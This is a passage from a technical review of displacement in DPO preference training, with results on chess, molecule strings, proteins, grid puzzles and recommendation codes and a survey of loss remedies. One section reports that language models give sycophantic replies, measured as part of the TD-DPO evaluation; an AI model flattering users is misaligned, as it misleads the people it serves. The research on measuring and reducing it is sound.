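In earlier runs with a weak SFT-style term, the log-probability of the moves after the right description fell by 0.34 per move, which makes a typical game tens of thousands of times less likely. The model also lost 50 to 145 Elo points. After a 145-point loss, it would score about 30% against an opponent it used to equal. Badanin's explanation is that the model learned a shortcut, making the moves after a wrong description unlikely by letting descriptions in general disrupt its play.

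In that version, the description entered the network as a single vector, so each layer that used it added the same vector at every position in the game. This resembles the shared shift in hidden states that Li and colleagues found in collapsed language models. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Badanin's results concern likelihood and play, not the direction hidden states moved in.

DPO also failed when Badanin tried to make the model imitate individual top players. SFT followed by DPO produced ratings of 1,226 to 1,374, compared with 1,890 for the base model. The ratings alone don't show whether displacement caused the drop. Chess programs can also hide damage that shifts probability onto illegal moves, because a separate program tracks the board and allows only legal ones.

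### Molecules: one alphabet, different results

SMILES notation represents a molecule as a string. Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits close rings. Acetic acid, for example, is CC(=O)O. A string is invalid if a bracket or ring is left open or an atom has an impossible number of bonds. Software can check these rules exactly, so broken output is easy to detect.

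*Preference Optimization for Molecular Language Models* applied DPO to two tasks in this notation, each with a recurrent network and a transformer. In the first task, a molecule had to pass a set of chemists' filters, such as limits on weight and a ban on reactive fragments. In the second, a classifier had to predict that the molecule would act on EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers. For each task, the researchers sampled 100,000 strings from the model and used the labels to form pairs. The table shows results from 10,000 new strings per model. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that are distinct, and diversity measures how much they differ.

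| Task and network | Valid | Unique | Diversity | Has the wanted property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, recurrent | 99.5% → 99.4% | 99.5% → 98.6% | 0.857 → 0.849 | 53% → 87% |
| Filters, transformer | 99.5% → 99.4% | 99.5% → 99.2% | 0.856 → 0.847 | 52% → 93% |
| EGFR, recurrent | 95.5% → 95.1% | 94.2% → 87.1% | 0.865 → 0.829 | 10% → 60% |
| EGFR, transformer | 93.9% → 87.1% | 92.7% → 76.3% | 0.864 → 0.799 | 9% → 79% |

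DPO did almost no damage in the filter task, but in the EGFR task the transformer's share of invalid strings doubled. Out of 10,000 samples, it produced about 6,650 distinct valid molecules after DPO, down from 8,700. Both tasks used the same notation, so the notation alone can't explain the difference. The EGFR models had extra fine-tuning on 115,000 related molecules, which is another possible cause.

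The paper suggests that the EGFR task had too few preferred examples. Only about 9% of the sampled molecules counted as active, while about half passed the filters. If training used every inactive molecule once, each active one would appear in about ten pairs. Training ran for 80 passes through the data, so the model saw the same few preferred strings many times.

The loss of variety follows partly from the researchers' goal, since a model that moves from 9% to 79% predicted actives has to concentrate on a smaller part of chemistry. The loss of validity is harder to justify, because an invalid string is useless for either task. The classifier needs a molecule's structure and cannot label an invalid string, so the training pairs presumably contained none. If so, the DPO loss did not directly constrain the probability of invalid strings. But the same reasoning applies to the filter task, where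 validity held up, and without log-probabilities we can't tell whether preferred molecules lost probability in either task.

In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) used invalid strings as the rejected outputs. Their models have 82,000 or 206,000 parameters and generate SMILES strings with a vocabulary of 50 characters. For each model, they sampled up to 10,000 molecules, paired valid strings with invalid ones, and ran DPO for five passes at $\beta=0.1$.

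| Starting model | Valid before DPO | Valid after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 206,000 parameters | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 82,000 parameters | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| 206,000 parameters, trained to copy a larger model | 96.7% | 98.3% |

These changes are small, and with one run per model and 1,000 samples per evaluation, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. A measure of distance from the training molecules grew slightly in all three cases. The test was also mild, because a model whose outputs are valid 98.5% of the time yields only about 150 invalid strings to train on in 10,000 samples.

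However, validity would probably have fallen noticeably if DPO had moved much probability to invalid characters. Strings in this dataset average about 38 characters, and one bad character can make a string invalid. If a model puts 0.2 percentage points more probability on such characters at each position, validity drops from 98% to about 90%. Jindal and Ju saw a drop of this size when they trained a model to imitate a larger model's full probability distribution, which they attribute to probability spread over invalid characters. DPO caused no such drop, but the preferred strings may still have lost probability to other valid ones.

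### Proteins and grid puzzles: pairs that differ in a few symbols

Protein engineers often start from one natural protein, change a few of its amino acids and measure how well each variant works. Any two such variants are nearly identical sequences in a 20-letter alphabet. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) trained on pairs of these variants, drawn from sets of 76 to 1,833.

Their model, ESM-2, does not write from left to right. It predicts hidden letters from the visible letters on both sides. To score a pair, g-DPO hides the set $D$ of all positions where the two variants differ and approximates each variant's log-probability as

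$$\log p(y)\approx\sum_{i\in D}\log p(y_i\mid y_{\setminus D}),$$

where $y_{\setminus D}$ is the sequence with those positions hidden. The visible letters are the same for both variants.

This scoring removes the mechanism behind the edit-distance argument, because the loss includes only the letters that differ, and they compete for probability in the same context. Changes to the network's weights can still affect predictions at other positions.

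After DPO, the model's scores ranked held-out variants more accurately, and the sequences it generated had better predicted function. Laboratory tests on two of the proteins showed no significant difference between standard DPO and g-DPO, a faster version. When Ferragu and colleagues restricted training to increasingly similar variants, performance stayed the same at first and then declined, which they attribute to the loss of useful comparisons. The ranking results do not rule out displacement, because a ranking stays the same if every variant loses the same amount of log-probability.

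Other protein pairs hardly resemble each other. *Enhancing Safe and Controllable Protein Generation via Knowledge Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) pairs a harmful natural protein, such as a toxin, with a different, benign natural protein that has related functions in a biological database. Its loss also omits the reference model. Results from variants of a single protein may therefore not apply to these pairs, even though all the proteins use the same 20 letters.

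Grid puzzles are a more demanding test of whether a small vocabulary is dangerous, because they combine few symbols, near-identical pairs and usually a single correct answer. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply that transformation to a new grid. Language models read and write the ten colours as the digits 0 to 9.

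In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) used the correct grid as the preferred output and altered it to make rejected ones. They shifted the whole grid, thickened or thinned its shapes, or added noise to 5% of the cells, which changes at most about five digits in a 10-by-10 grid. For one benchmark, they also edited the program that generates the correct answer so that it followed a different rule.

They trained three language models with trimmed vocabularies, using four types of altered grid on six benchmarks. Some combinations did not apply, which left 66 comparisons with the SFT model. Accuracy rose in 61, stayed the same in two and fell in three. All three drops were below one percentage point and came from the same model on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark. Many of the gains were also small. Half a percentage point on the original benchmark of 400 puzzles is two puzzles.

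Most of these scores come from a system that generates many candidate answers and then selects among them. Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether DPO improved the selection or the candidates. Both improved slightly, and the system found a correct candidate for about two more items per benchmark on average. Without these extra steps, accuracy rose by 0.25 points in two models and did not change in the third.

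If the correct grids had lost much probability to wrong ones, the system should have found fewer of them. The study is therefore evidence that near-identical pairs in a ten-symbol task do not always cause catastrophic displacement. But the training was gentle, with a single pass, a low learning rate and updates to small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The study reports accuracy, which would not show a fall in preferred log-probability too small to change the answers.

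### Item codes with shared prefixes

Some recommendation systems also generate their output token by token. In *SPAR* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each video on the streaming platform Youku has a three-token code, such as 17-06-42, and the model recommends a video by generating its code. Videos with similar content tend to have codes that start with the same tokens.

If the preferred code is 17-06-42 and the rejected one is 17-06-51, the shared prefix 17-06 cancels in the loss but, as in text, can still lose probability through shared weights. If the probability of 17 as the first token drops from 0.30 to 0.10, every video whose code starts with 17 becomes a third as likely, even if it was in no training pair. Such systems usually generate codes with beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial codes at each step, so it can drop all of these videos at once.

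On Youku, the most popular 1% of first tokens account for 47% of past viewing activity, and the most popular 1% of complete codes account for 71%. A model that has learned this distribution may put much of its probability on a few codes, and squeezing is strongest when probability is concentrated.

SPAR uses a reward model to compare the model's own beam-search candidates, forms preference pairs from them, and trains on the SFT and DPO losses together. One possible reason for joint training is that the video a user actually watched may be neither candidate in a pair, and DPO then does nothing to keep its probability from falling. The SFT loss directly raises the probability of that video and its prefix. Zhang and colleagues report that the complete system increased watch time by 3.95% in a seven-day test, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of joint training from that of the system's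 other new parts.

Codes this short may also lack the protection that, according to Li and colleagues, keeps DPO stable on long answers. By their formula, the gradient for a three-token code at $\beta=0.1$ becomes negligible only when the margin reaches about 17 per token.

### Repetition that was there before DPO

A narrow set of valid outputs can cause repetition by itself. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to recommend products by generating their titles. They blocked every token that could not continue a real title. The probability distributions over the remaining tokens were steep, so repeated sampling often returned the same product. The models had an ordinary language-model vocabulary, so the low entropy came from the list of products and not from a small alphabet.

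Tan and colleagues trained with GRPO instead of DPO. One of their objections to DPO in recommendation is that the rejected items are often too easy, because they come from random sampling or a frozen model. Rejected outputs that already have low probability under the model are also the ones that produce the squeezing effect.

Protein language models produce repetitive sequences even without preference training. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared natural proteins with sequences from ESM-3 and ProtGPT2. ESM-3 tended to produce long runs of one amino acid, while ProtGPT2 repeated short patterns such as AGAGAG. Highly repetitive proteins often fail to fold into a stable shape. The researchers argue that a collapse can take few forms because the alphabet has only 20 letters. That explains why the failures look alike, but it doesn't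 show whether they are more common than in text.

*NotaGen* addressed a similar problem before applying DPO. Models that generate music for large ensembles can degenerate into blank bars, because most instruments rest for much of a piece. Removing rest-only bars from the training data largely fixed this. A study that finds repetition after DPO therefore needs to measure it in the model before DPO as well.

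Measures of repetition also need a baseline for each alphabet. Zhang and colleagues count runs of four or more identical letters as suspicious. A random sequence of 256 letters contains about 0.03 such runs if it uses 20 equally common letters, but about three if it uses the four letters of DNA. Another common measure, the share of neighbouring letter pairs that are distinct, also depends on alphabet size. DNA has only 16 possible pairs, so even a random sequence of 256 letters scores at most 6%.

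### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the recommendation studies, whose reported results do not isolate the effect of DPO.

| Study | Symbols | Preferred and rejected outputs | Preferred log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotaGen, plain DPO | Text characters | Model's own pieces, more and less like human works | Fell, no figure | Worse music |
| Molecule filters | SMILES characters | Model's own molecules, passing and failing | Not reported | Almost no loss of validity or variety |
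| EGFR molecules | SMILES characters | Model's own molecules, predicted active and inactive | Not reported | Less variety; lower validity, mainly in the transformer |
| SMolLM | 50 characters | Valid and invalid strings | Not reported | Validity changed by −0.9 to +1.6 points |
| g-DPO | 20 amino acids | Better and worse variants of one protein | Not in the main results | Better ranking and predicted function |
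| CHSM8, weak SFT-style term | 64, 64, 6 and 5 options per move | Same moves, right and wrong descriptions | Fell by 0.34 per move | Lost 50–145 Elo |
| CHSM8, final model | 64, 64, 6 and 5 options per move | Same moves, right and wrong descriptions | Fell by 0.04 per move | Style improved, strength unchanged without a prompt |
| DIARC | 10 digits | Correct and altered grids | Not reported | Accuracy rose in 61 of 66 comparisons |

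The number of symbols does not predict the result. Models mostly improved on the ten-digit task, while results on molecule strings ranged from no visible harm to twice as much invalid output. Chess models using the same set of symbols had both good and bad results, depending largely on the extra terms in the loss.

The amount of pressure on the preferred outputs may explain more. The damaging EGFR run made 80 passes over data with few preferred examples, while the grid models made one pass and SMolLM five passes over a few hundred pairs. The chess model did well once a stronger SFT-style term supported the moves after the right description. These studies differ in nearly everything else, so this explanation is still a hypothesis to test.

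The best evidence that displacement occurs with small alphabets comes from music and chess, but neither shows that it is worse there than with large vocabularies. Published results may make DPO look safer than it is, because researchers who see it fail can change the loss and mention the failure only briefly, as *NotaGen* does, or not at all.

### How to isolate vocabulary size

A controlled experiment could start with molecule strings, because software can check their validity and Jindal and Ju found that most small models train on them in a few hours on one processor. The experiment would change the vocabulary in three ways while keeping the architecture, molecules and preference pairs the same.

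1. **Unused tokens.** As in Murugan's test, the researchers add thousands of output tokens that never occur in the data, so only the number of competitors in the softmax changes.
2. **Copies.** Each of the 50 characters gets 20 interchangeable copies, and the training data use one at random each time. The vocabulary grows to 1,000 without changing the length of a string, and two strings have exactly the same token in the same place much less often. To compare results, the researchers add up the probabilities of all copies of a character.
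3. **Merged tokens.** Frequent groups of characters become single tokens, as in MuPT. This is what developers do in practice, but it also shortens the strings, so the comparison has to use the log-probability of whole molecules instead of single tokens.

Each model would first go through SFT until all of them fit held-out molecules about equally well. One set of DPO runs would then use pairs of near-identical molecules, and another would use pairs of unrelated molecules. Researchers should compare the runs at equal margins as well as after equal numbers of steps, because a model that learns the pairs faster may also displace the preferred outputs sooner. Over several runs, they would need to record the log-probability of the preferred outputs, which tokens gain probability, how many strings are valid and how many are distinct.

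In the bag-of-words calculation, only the tokens that are likely at the start matter. It predicts that unused tokens will make no difference and that copies will delay the fall of the preferred output. If unused tokens did reduce displacement, the size of the softmax would have an effect that the calculation does not account for.

The first test could be run with less effort on the grid puzzles. Yang and colleagues trimmed their models' vocabularies for this task, so repeating the same SFT and DPO with the full vocabulary would restore the unused tokens without changing the grids, the preference pairs or the length of any answer.

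## Changes to the loss and the data that protect preferred outputs

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, measured relative to the reference model, so it doesn't stop both outputs from losing probability. Some remedies make the loss also depend on the preferred output's own probability. Others weaken the push against the rejected output, which can also lower the preferred output's probability. A developer can also keep the loss unchanged and change the preference pairs in the training data.

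### Holding up the preferred output

DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred output is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(m_\theta-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}\right)\right)\right)\right].$$

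Here $\lambda$ is a positive constant. When the preferred output's probability is at or above its reference value, the penalty is zero and training is ordinary DPO. Below that value, the update becomes $(1+\lambda)g^+-g^-$ instead of $g^+-g^-$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The penalty also keeps the weighting factor high for a pair whose preferred output is losing probability.

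Several other groups in 2024 added an SFT-style likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right],$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred output. Some versions omit the division by length. This term acts from the first step, whatever the preferred output's probability, and it doesn't fade as the margin grows. For a 100-token output with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the total upward push starts at 1.2 times the downward one. By the time the margin reaches 30, DPO's own push has shrunk to about a tenth of its initial strength and the ratio is 3.1.

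The table shows the effect of a stronger upward push on the earlier pair, which has gradient lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6. DPO lowers the probability of that pair's preferred output.

| Upward push, relative to the downward one | Preferred change | Rejected change | Margin change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| 6 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| 21 | +19.8 | +21.2 | −1.4 |

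Doubling the upward push on the preferred output has the intended effect. Multiplying it by 6, as DPO-Positive does with $\lambda=5$, makes both outputs more likely, and multiplying it by 21 shrinks the margin between them. DPO-Positive applies the extra push only until the preferred output is back at its reference probability, while the likelihood term keeps pushing beyond that point.

DPO-Positive has helped only a little on near-identical pairs. Fodeh and colleagues used it as a baseline in their work on extracting JSON records. It beat plain DPO on 19 of the 24 scores discussed earlier, but the average gain over all 24 was 0.55 points.

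The penalty depends only on the probability of the whole output, so it can miss a drop in a single important token. Suppose that 20 easy tokens rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.99 while one decisive token falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The output's log-probability rises by 0.11, so the penalty stays at zero even though the model now usually gets the decisive token wrong. The penalty also does not protect outputs outside the pairs, which may be why perplexity rose in *NotaGen* even with DPO-Positive.

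The likelihood term trains the model to imitate the preferred outputs, which is harmful if they are worse than what the model already writes. For a strong model, this would be true of many of the preferred outputs in UltraFeedback.

### Weakening the push on the rejected output

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected output's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so that the margin becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-f\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

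A small step then changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to $\|g^+\|^2-f\,g^+\cdot g^-$. For the pair in the table above, the preferred output stops falling once $f$ is below 0.83. Lowering $f$ helps the preferred output only if the two gradients have a positive inner product, which was true of 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for an SFT version of Llama-3-8B. In the other pairs, pushing the rejected output down raises the preferred one, so the preferred output rises less when $f$ is smaller.

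The factor also makes it harder for a model to move probability to other outputs without a higher loss, as model B did with nearly all its probability in the example at the start. The table gives the modified margin for models A and B, the quantity that $\beta$ multiplies inside the logistic function. A higher margin means a lower loss.

| Loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 | 1.10 |
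| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=1$ | 1.10 | −1.20 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=1.05$ | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| SquaredPO | 1.66 | 79.0 |

Model A has the lower loss with $f=0.95$, but model B does with $f=1.05$, because an equal fall in both log-probabilities then reduces the loss. This is a likely reason why Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text when trained with $f=1.05$.

With the factor set to 0.95, DPO-Shift kept the preferred outputs in the UltraFeedback test set far more likely than DPO did. Their perplexity was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.22 instead of 0.05. This setting did not improve scores on MT-Bench, where another model grades answers from 1 to 10. DPO-Shift scored 6.44 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and the two methods tied with Qwen2-7B. Across both models and all 16 ways of setting the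 factor, including schedules that changed it during training, DPO-Shift beat DPO in 10 of 32 cases. Values near 0.5 did worst because the model learned less from comparing preferred and rejected outputs.

*ACPO* adjusts the factor during training. If $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the implicit rewards of the two outputs, its loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+-\hat\alpha r^-)$ with

$$\hat\alpha=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r^+-\delta\,(|y^+|+|y^-|)}{r^-},\;0,\;1\right).$$

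The clip keeps the factor between 0 and 1, and the gradient calculation treats the factor as a constant. The target for the gap between the two rewards is $\delta$ times the combined length of the outputs. If the gap is below the target and the rejected reward is negative, the factor is 1 and the update matches DPO's. When the gap exceeds the target, the factor falls below 1 and weakens the downward push on the rejected output. For example, with $\delta=0.1$, two 100-token outputs have a target of 20. If their rewards are +8 and −20, the gap is 28 and the factor is 0.6. In the experiments, the factor stayed between 0.3 and 0.95.

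With $\delta=0.1$, the target is a log-probability gap of 1 per token, or a factor of 2.7, because the rewards already include $\beta=0.1$. The paper instead equates this $\delta$ with making each token about 1.1 times as likely. The target grows with length, so the push starts to weaken at a smaller margin when outputs are short. For two three-token outputs, this happens at a log-probability margin of 6.

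In the image-and-text experiment described earlier, the preferred outputs had an average implicit reward of about +2 after DPO and near +10 after ACPO. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 before preference training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. The roughly 320,000 training pairs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

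Pipano and colleagues start from the penalty behind the loss. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures, the f-divergences, of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $f$ is a function, unrelated to DPO-Shift's factor. For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, and its minimum at $t=1/e\approx0.37$ gives the 37% ceiling in Pipano and colleagues' theorem. If the minimum lies at 1 or above, the theorem no longer implies that outputs in the data must lose probability. The penalty still leads to a DPO-like loss as long as the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions although it isn't convex. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ in DPO with $(\log t)/t$.

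A loss that escapes the theorem may still cause displacement, and Pipano and colleagues say their condition is necessary but not proved sufficient. As the table shows, SquaredPO gives model B a far lower loss than model A. SquaredPO protects preferred outputs mainly because it soon stops pushing the rejected output down. If the preferred output stays at its reference probability while the rejected one drops to 4% of its own reference probability, then at $\beta=0.1$ SquaredPO's push on the rejected output is about 7% of its initial strength, while DPO's is still 84%.

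The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model.

| Passes through the data | DPO wins | SquaredPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first training pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass, compared with nearly all under DPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the starting model, and stopping DPO after one pass would have worked as well. The researchers used settings that suit DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

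### Treating tokens differently

A loss can also protect individual tokens. To the DPO loss, Fodeh and colleagues' TAB-PO adds

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\,\big(-\log p_t\big)}{\max\left(1,\sum_t g_t\right)},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of the preferred output, and $g_t$ is 1 if that probability is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Only tokens about which the model is unsure receive the extra push. If 4 tokens in a 200-token record are below the threshold, each gets 50 times the weight it would have in a likelihood term averaged over the whole record.

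TAB-PO beat plain DPO on all 24 of the scores discussed earlier, by 6.7 points on average. The main comparison includes DPO-Positive and several other variants, but not DPO with an ordinary likelihood term, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selecting tokens. Performance dropped when the threshold was too high or too low. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a correct token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60 gets no protection.

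Lai and colleagues instead change the weights of tokens in the rejected output. Their method, TD-DPO, finds the longest passage the two outputs share, repeats the search on the remaining text, and treats unmatched tokens as edited. In the rejected output's log-ratio, it doubles the weight of edited tokens and halves the weight of shared ones. The preferred output keeps its normal weights.

In the earlier pair of sentences about 12 and 15 apples, the downward push on the shared opening is now half as strong as the upward push. The two no longer cancel, so the loss in effect includes a likelihood term for the opening. The same weights apply to "apples", the full stop and the end marker, so a net downward push on them is less likely.

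When the weight of "15" is doubled, the logit of "12" at that position gets a push of +1 and that of "15" a push of −2, but every token's logit also gets an upward push proportional to the token's probability. This extra push causes squeezing, which plain DPO avoids at the position where the outputs first differ.

TD-DPO made replies less sycophantic than DPO did in all three models tested. The share of replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy rose from 78.6% to 88.5% in a Chinese version of Llama 3, from 79.7% to 89.0% in Yi-1.5-9B, and from 86.8% to 92.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. TD-DPO also removed the repetition described earlier, but good reference replies still became less likely. In the Qwen model, their average negative log-likelihood was 2.51, so more than half of the rise that DPO had caused remained.

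A match between passages is less meaningful when the alphabet is small. Two random 100-letter DNA strings usually share a run of six or seven letters by chance, and TD-DPO would treat that run as a shared passage.

### Removing pairs or using them differently

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, roughly 18 pairs per model. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term to the loss and keeping all the pairs also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the rates less than filtering did.

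Filtering takes little compute, but it discards preference pairs. The reason it works is also less clear than it seems, because the filter favours pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, which are the clearest examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted. The main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on a random 5% of the pairs. So little training might by itself explain why refusals did not drop, but not why they rose.

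Developers can apply the same idea when they create pairs, for example by pairing a refusal with a compliant answer instead of with another refusal. This is harder when the model must learn a small distinction, such as one wrong digit or an unclosed ring in a molecule string.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue against discarding difficult pairs, meaning those whose two outputs received similar quality ratings. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 easy, medium or difficult pairs from UltraFeedback, the difficult ones gave the worst results. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the easier pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then runs SFT on the preferred outputs of the difficult pairs and ignores the rejected ones.

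The table shows how often the trained Llama-3-8B models beat GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. SelectiveDPO is an existing method that uses the loss to identify difficult pairs and discards them.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
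| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, rating gap below 0.5 counts as difficult | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The best version of MixDPO used SFT on 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. With about half of the pairs moved to SFT, the model won less often than before preference training. The gains also depended on the benchmark, although the paper describes them as consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user questions, MixDPO with Llama-3-8B won 16.6% of comparisons and DPO won 20.4%.

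This doesn't contradict the CHES result, because a small rating gap is not the same as similar internal representations. Two equally good essays may have little in common, and two solutions that differ in one digit may have very different ratings. Pang and colleagues also measured answer quality, not the probability of preferred outputs. Their result suggests that a developer could use the preferred outputs of pairs with high CHES scores for SFT instead of discarding those pairs, but they did not test this.

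### Training towards a finite margin

DPO treats each label as certain, so a wider margin always lowers its loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* first trains a separate reward model $r$ and uses its scores to set a target for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\, m_\theta(y_1,y_2)\Big)^2\right],$$

where $m_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ is the usual margin with $y_1$ in the place of the preferred output and $y_2$ in that of the rejected one. If the reward model scores two outputs 2 points apart and $\beta=0.1$, the target margin is 20, and training narrows any margin that overshoots it. The pairs need no human labels, so a developer can sample as many as the budget allows. If they covered every possible output, the best model under this loss would also be the best under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

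With only a few pairs, the distillation loss leaves the model as much freedom as DPO does. Models A and B have the same margin, so they have the same loss. A "pessimistic" version adds a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the average fall in log-probability over the reference model's own outputs. By the earlier calculation, this divergence is 0.09 for model A and 1.36 for model B, so the pessimistic version favours A.

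The main experiment tested resistance to misleading labels, not displacement. It used training sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, in which the labels favoured the longer summary between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation, particularly the pessimistic version, did about as well as DPO on unbiased preferences and significantly better on biased ones. It also requires training a reward model and scoring the pairs once in advance. If the reward model is poor, the language model still learns its errors. To reduce this risk, one variant uses five reward models trained on data with different length biases.

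### Good outputs outside the pairs

Most of these remedies protect only the preferred outputs in the data. Suppose a model writes two-letter strings and learns to prefer "ab" to "cb". The string "ca" is just as good as "ab", but most of these remedies would not protect it because it appears in no pair.

| | First letter "a" | First letter "c" | "ab" (preferred) | "cb" (rejected) | "ca" (good, not in the data) |
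|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.064 |

The probability of the preferred output, "ab", has more than doubled, so DPO-Positive applies no penalty. Yet "ca" has lost 60% of its probability because it starts with the same letter as the rejected output. Adding a likelihood term for "ab" would reduce the probability of "ca" further, since raising the probability of "a" in the first position lowers that of "c".

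With four equally common letters, a quarter of all strings start with the same letter as the rejected one. With 50,000 equally common tokens, the share would be 1 in 50,000. But a text model may have only a few plausible first tokens, so low entropy can cause the problem as well as a small alphabet. When many good outputs share those first symbols, the training pairs can include only a few of those outputs.

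The model can also fail elsewhere while the preferred output stays likely. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the probability taken from rejected outputs accumulated after the end of the answer.

Protecting good outputs beyond those in the preference pairs requires examples from outside the pairs. The KL term in pessimistic distillation provides this protection in principle because it averages over the outputs the reference model tends to write, but a finite sample may miss rare good ones. A developer can also mix in SFT on a broad set of good examples. Both methods make it harder for the trained model to move away from the reference model, including where the reference model is wrong.

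### What to record during training

Margin accuracy, the share of pairs with a margin above zero, is a common measure of progress, but it can stay the same while the preferred outputs' probabilities change substantially. When *DPO-Shift* compared a factor of 0.99 with plain DPO, accuracy and the margin distribution were nearly identical, but the preferred log-probabilities were visibly higher with the factor. In the *ACPO* experiments, DPO, DPO-Shift and ACPO all reached average reward gaps of roughly 27 to 30, although preferred outputs gained about twice as much reward under ACPO as under DPO-Shift.

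The following measurements would expose the problems that margin accuracy misses.

| Measurement | How to take it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred and rejected log-probabilities | Separately, on training and held-out pairs, and for good outputs outside the pairs | Both outputs falling; harm to other good outputs |
| Shared and differing tokens | Average change in log-probability since SFT for each group | Damage to tokens that have nothing to do with the preference |
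| Entropy | At each position of held-out outputs, along with the top token and its probability | Squeezing, dispersion or a vocabulary well |
| Stopping probability | Probability of the end marker where a good output ends, and at earlier positions | Outputs that run on or stop too soon |
| Validity | Share of raw samples that pass the task's rules, before any program removes or corrects errors | Probability moving to broken outputs |
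| Uniqueness | Share of valid samples that are distinct | Concentration on a few outputs |
| Repetition | Repeated sequences, compared with the SFT model | Loops that preference training caused or worsened |

Lai and colleagues split the tokens into groups, which matters because a few large changes can dominate the total. If the stopping probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the share of replies that run past their proper end rises from 5% to 40%, even if every earlier token is as likely as before.

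Interpreting a drop in entropy requires checking whether the top token changed, because both squeezing and a vocabulary well can lower entropy. Squeezing strengthens the existing top token, while a vocabulary well replaces it. In the four-token example of squeezing, one step lowers the entropy from 1.24 to 0.89 bits. Dispersion over many unlikely tokens raises entropy.

Validity and uniqueness have to be measured on samples drawn with the same decoding settings each time. A model that writes one correct molecule 10,000 times scores 100% on validity and 0.01% on uniqueness. Every measurement also needs a baseline from the model before DPO and several readings during training, because comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the temporary rise of "Yes" in the Persona runs.
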